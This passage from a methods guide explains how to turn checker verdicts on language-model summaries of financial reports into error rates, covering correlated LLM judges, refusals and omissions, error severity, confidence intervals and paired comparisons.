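Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families as judges of entailment. On the main data set, the correlation between judges was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to only 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges would almost never have agreed on a wrong answer.

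The best single judge matched the panel on one data set (71.8% against 72.0%) and beat it on the other two (84.2% against 77.7%, and 91.2% against 88.7%). Kohli identified the best judge using the same labels that measured its accuracy, which slightly inflates that figure. The best judge also wasn't the same model on every data set, so an evaluator without labelled data couldn't have known which one to choose.

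Some evidence favours panels of judges. Kohli cites a 2024 study by Verga and colleagues in which panels of smaller, varied models did better than single large judges on six data sets. But Kohli argues that a panel naturally beats an average judge and should have to beat the best one. With FaithJudge, a majority vote helped on some data sets but not on FaithBench, where o3-mini alone scored 84.0% and the panels about 80%. Panels reduce self-preference but don't remove it.

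Judges from different companies can still make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an error correlation of 0.56 among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 when they chose the better of two responses, which gave the three an effective size of 1.4 independent judges. Adding five small open models to a panel of six leading ones doubled its effective size from 1.9 to 3.8 and raised its accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. But the three-judge panel of GPT, Claude and Grok reached 93.3%, so a more independent panel isn't always more accurate.

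For checking figures, code that recalculates the result is probably a better second checker than another language model, because it fails for different reasons than the first model does. The evaluator should test any combination of checkers on the labelled sample as if it were one checker, counting one verdict per claim. Hossain and colleagues found that treating every judge's vote as separate evidence produced a significant difference between two systems in up to 28% of comparisons where a proper test found none.

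## Turning verdicts into an error rate

Two evaluators can start from the same verdicts and rank two systems in opposite orders. The ranking depends on whether they count wrong claims or documents with at least one wrong claim, how they treat refusals, and whether a small rounding error weighs as much as a loss reported as a profit. Evaluators must still make these choices after correcting for the checker's mistakes. In a small test, chance can also reverse the ranking.

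### Claims or documents

Suppose a generator writes reports with 40 figures each and gets 1% of the figures wrong. If the errors are independent, the share of reports with at least one error is:

$$1-(1-0.01)^{40}\approx 33\%$$

If a report contains 40 figures and each independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that the report contains at least one error is about 33%. At an error rate of 0.1% per figure, that chance is about 4%. The error rate per figure matters to a reader who looks up one figure, while the chance of any error matters to someone who has to approve the whole report.

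Errors are independent if an error in one figure doesn't make an error in another more likely. They often aren't, because a generator that misreads a table's heading may get every figure from that table wrong. In 100 reports of 40 figures each, a 1% error rate means 40 wrong figures. If each is in a different report, 40% of the reports contain an error. If they come from four misread tables of ten figures, each table in a different report, 4% do. The evaluator therefore has to count both the wrong figures and the reports that contain them, instead of calculating one rate from the other.

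Clustering can also reverse a comparison:

| | Wrong figures (of 4,000) | Reports with an error (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| System A, with scattered errors | 40 | 33 |
| System B, which misreads whole tables | 80 | 8 |

OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from the release of GPT-5, shows a small reversal of this kind. In it, 12.7% of o3's claims were wrong, compared with 12.9% of GPT-4o's. But 22.0% of o3's responses contained a major error, compared with 20.6% of GPT-4o's. One possible reason is that o3 made more claims per response. The chart's figures imply about 1.1 wrong claims per response for o3 and 1.0 for GPT-4o. Another is that the first measure counts every wrong claim, while the second counts only major errors. The gaps are also small enough to be due to chance.

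OpenAI used the same two measures for GPT-5.2 in its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). In *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), OpenAI changed the second measure to the share of responses with any factual error, so readers can't compare it with the earlier one. The newer rates also don't show how often ordinary users encounter errors, because OpenAI chose prompts that were likely to cause them.

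A report of a relative change also needs to give the underlying rates. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2*, responses with errors were 30% less common with GPT-5.2 than with GPT-5.1. That could mean a drop from 10% to 7% or from 1% to 0.7%.

### Refusals and omissions

Suppose two systems get the same 100 questions about annual reports, all of which the reports answer.

| | System A | System B |
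|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 94 | 57 |
| Wrong answers | 6 | 3 |
| Refusals | 0 | 40 |
| Wrong answers as a share of answers given | 6% | 5% |
| Right answers as a share of all questions | 94% | 57% |

System B has the lower error rate but gives far fewer right answers. It may not be more accurate on the questions it answers. If five of System A's six errors were on questions that System B refused, then System A made one error on the 60 questions that System B answered, while System B made three.

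The better choice depends on how harmful an error is. If a right answer earns one point, a refusal earns zero, and a wrong answer loses *k* points, System A scores 94 − 6*k* and System B scores 57 − 3*k*. System B is better only if *k* is above about 12. That might be true for a figure in a court filing, but probably not for a first draft that someone will check.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and declined 52%, while o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong and declined 1%. By accuracy alone, o4-mini was slightly better, even though it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this kind of scoring rewards models for guessing. But if only the error rate among answers given is reported,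 a model can improve its score by declining anything difficult.

An omission in a summary is equivalent to a refusal but harder to notice. A summary of the Harrow Foods report that gives only the company's revenue is unlikely to contain an error. To measure omissions, the evaluator can make a list, before reading any generated text, of the figures a summary should include. If the list has 20 figures, a summary that gives only 10 of them, all correctly, has an error rate of 0% but covers half the list. A summary that gives all 20 with one mistake has an error rate of 5% but provides 19 correct figures. Most readers would prefer the second summary, unless the mistake is serious.

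### How serious an error is

Accountants call an error "material" if a sensible reader of the accounts would probably think it important. Under a common rule of thumb, an error of less than 5% is immaterial.

The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999) accepts this rule as a first step but rejects relying on it alone. A small error can turn a loss into a profit, hide a change in a trend, or conceal that a company missed analysts' forecasts or broke the terms of a loan. Suppose Harrow Foods' bank requires an annual profit of at least $31.5 million. If the company made $31.0 million but a summary gives $32.0 million, an error of only 3.2% hides the breach.

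A percentage also depends on what the evaluator divides by. A $2.0 million error in Harrow Foods' revenue is 0.5% of revenue but 6.5% of profit.

Companies don't always treat errors above 5% of earnings as material, either. In *The Materiality of Accounting Errors*, Acito, Burks and Johnson studied letters between companies and the SEC about accounting errors. In most of these cases, managers judged an error immaterial although it exceeded 5% of earnings. Because managers have an interest in reaching that conclusion, the finding shows how flexible materiality is but doesn't establish where the limit should be.

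The SEC staff also want companies to consider errors separately and then together, and not to let one material error cancel another. If a company overstates its revenue and its costs by the same amount, its profit is right but its accounts are still misleading. For the same reason, an evaluator shouldn't average signed errors, because an error of +10% and another of −10% would average to zero.

The bulletin is about companies' own accounts, but the same reasoning suggests three separate counts for generated text:

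- **Harmless rounding:** "$412 million" for $412.6 million, which should round to $413 million.
- **Wrong figures:** "$421.6 million" for $412.6 million, in a text that still correctly describes revenue as rising.
- **Errors that change a conclusion:** the $32.0 million profit that hides the broken loan terms.

A single total can favour the more dangerous system:

| Errors in 1,000 claims | System A | System B |
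|---|---|---|
| Harmless rounding | 20 | 2 |
| Wrong figures | 4 | 6 |
| Errors that change a conclusion | 1 | 7 |
| Total | 25 | 15 |

The third count requires judgement, because a figure can matter to a lender but not to a customer. The evaluator should decide in advance who the readers are and which conclusions they will draw, such as whether profit rose and whether the company met its forecast. Whoever sorts the errors shouldn't know which system made them.

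### The margin of error

The usual 95% confidence interval for an error rate *p̂* measured on *n* cases is:

$$\hat p\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

If the test finds no errors, this interval has a width of zero, as if the true rate were certain to be 0%. The Wilson interval avoids this problem. With *z* = 1.96, its limits are:

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

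For zero errors, the upper limit simplifies to *z*²/(*n* + *z*²). Panda used this interval for Claude Sonnet 4, which raised no false alarms on 43 clean financial statements. The upper limit on its false-alarm rate is 3.84/46.84, or 8.2%. Lowering that limit to 1% would require about 380 clean statements with no false alarms.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, compared the methods on simulated tests. With 100 cases, the usual 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, while the Wilson interval and a simple Bayesian one did so close to 95% of the time. Their simulation covered error rates from 0% to 100%, and the usual interval does worse when errors are rare. If the true rate is 2%, about 13% of 100-case tests will find no errors, and the usual interval will miss the true rate in all of them.

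These formulas assume that the cases are independent, but claims from the same document are not. They share tables, headings and units, so 40 claims from one report contain less information than 40 claims from 40 reports. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) measured this effect on tests with groups of related questions. On DROP, which asks several questions about each passage, the standard error was 3.05 times as large once Miller accounted for the grouping. On another reading test, it was only 1.10 times as large, so no fixed adjustment suits every test.

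If each document has *m* claims and errors within a document have a correlation of *ρ*, the margin of error grows by a factor of about:

$$\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Suppose an evaluator checks 1,000 figures and finds 5% of them wrong. If the errors were independent, the margin of error would be 1.4 percentage points. If the figures come from 25 reports with 40 figures each, and the correlation between errors in the same report (*ρ*) is 0.1, the margin is 3.0 points. With the same *ρ* and ten figures from each of 100 reports, it would be 1.9 points. For a fixed number of claims, checking fewer per document across more documents therefore gives a more precise estimate.

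In practice, *ρ* is unknown. Miller's formula avoids it by using the errors themselves. If *s<sub>ic</sub>* is 1 when claim *i* in document *c* is wrong and 0 when it is right, and *s̄* is the overall error rate, the standard error is approximately:

$$\text{SE}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c\Big(\sum_i (s_{ic}-\bar s)\Big)^2}$$

The inner sum adds up the deviations within each document. It is large when errors cluster, and squaring it increases their effect.

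Another method is to draw whole documents at random, with replacement, and recalculate the error rate thousands of times. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this with groups of paraphrased questions. But Bowyer and colleagues found that both methods gave intervals that were too narrow in small tests. Only a Bayesian model with a separate error rate for each group was reliable at every size they tried.

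With few documents, a simpler option is to give each document one verdict and calculate a Wilson interval from the verdicts. If 1,000 figures from 25 reports contain no errors, treating the figures as independent gives an upper limit of 0.4% on the error rate per figure. Counting by report is more cautious and implies that up to 13% of reports could contain an error.

Testing more cases doesn't remove the uncertainty that comes from the choice of LLM judge and the wording of its prompt. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) included both in its standard errors. In two applications, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. An evaluator who uses an LLM judge should therefore repeat at least part of the test with another judge and another prompt.

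### Comparing two systems on the same documents

Some documents are harder than others for every system, so a comparison of two systems is more precise if both summarize the same documents and a paired test compares their results on each one. Similarly, a test of the effect of length is more precise if it uses the same questions at each length.

Suppose two systems each summarize the same 200 reports. System A makes an error in 30 of its summaries and System B in 18, a difference of six percentage points. Treated as separate samples, the results have a margin of error of 6.3 points, so the difference could be chance. The paired results are more informative:

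| | System B correct | System B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **System A correct** | 168 | 2 |
| **System A wrong** | 14 | 16 |

Only the 16 reports on which exactly one system made an error help show which system is better. If the systems were equally good, each of these reports would be as likely to favour one as the other. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 14 to 2, in either direction, would then be about 0.4%, so System B is probably better. This calculation is the exact version of McNemar's test.

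Panda used the test to compare Claude Sonnet 4 with GPT-4.1 as checkers. Claude alone was right in 41 cases and GPT-4.1 alone in none. Luck in the choice of cases would almost never produce such a split, but the test doesn't show that Claude would still do better with another prompt.

Two generators write different claims, so the evaluator can't compare them claim by claim, as is possible with two checkers that judge the same claims. Instead, the evaluator has to pair the generators' summaries by document and compare either whether each summary contains an error or how much the two error rates differ.

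When many systems are compared, some differences will probably look significant by chance. Panda's 14 models form 91 pairs, so at the usual 5% threshold, about four or five pairs would look different even if all the models were equally good. Panda therefore divided the threshold by 91, and most of the differences that didn't involve Claude Sonnet 4 were no longer significant.

A generator may also write a different summary each time it is given the same document. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for clustered and paired comparisons, notes that two runs of the same model can differ by more than the published gap between two models. Averaging several runs per document reduces this noise, but not the variance that comes from the choice of documents. In one of Miller's worked examples, using four answers per question instead of one halves the total variance, and no number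 of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

### What to report

The examples below describe an invented test of one generator on 200 annual reports.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Definition of an error | A claim that the annual report contradicts or doesn't support |
| Documents and how the evaluator chose them | 200 reports published in 2026, drawn at random, with a median length of 90,000 tokens |
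| Generator | Model version, prompt, settings, and one summary per report |
| Checker and its error rates | An LLM judge with 90% recall on labelled errors; a person confirmed every flag |
| Answer rate | 194 summaries and six refusals |
| Omissions | The summaries correctly gave 90% of the figures on a list written in advance |
| Errors per claim | 58 of 5,820 claims (1.0%) |
| Errors per document | 41 of 194 summaries (21%) |
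| Severity | 20 cases of harmless rounding, 30 wrong figures and 8 errors that change a conclusion |
| Margin of error and method | 16% to 27% of summaries contain an error (95% Wilson interval, one verdict per summary) |
| Comparisons | Which systems summarized the same reports, the paired test used, and the number of comparisons made |
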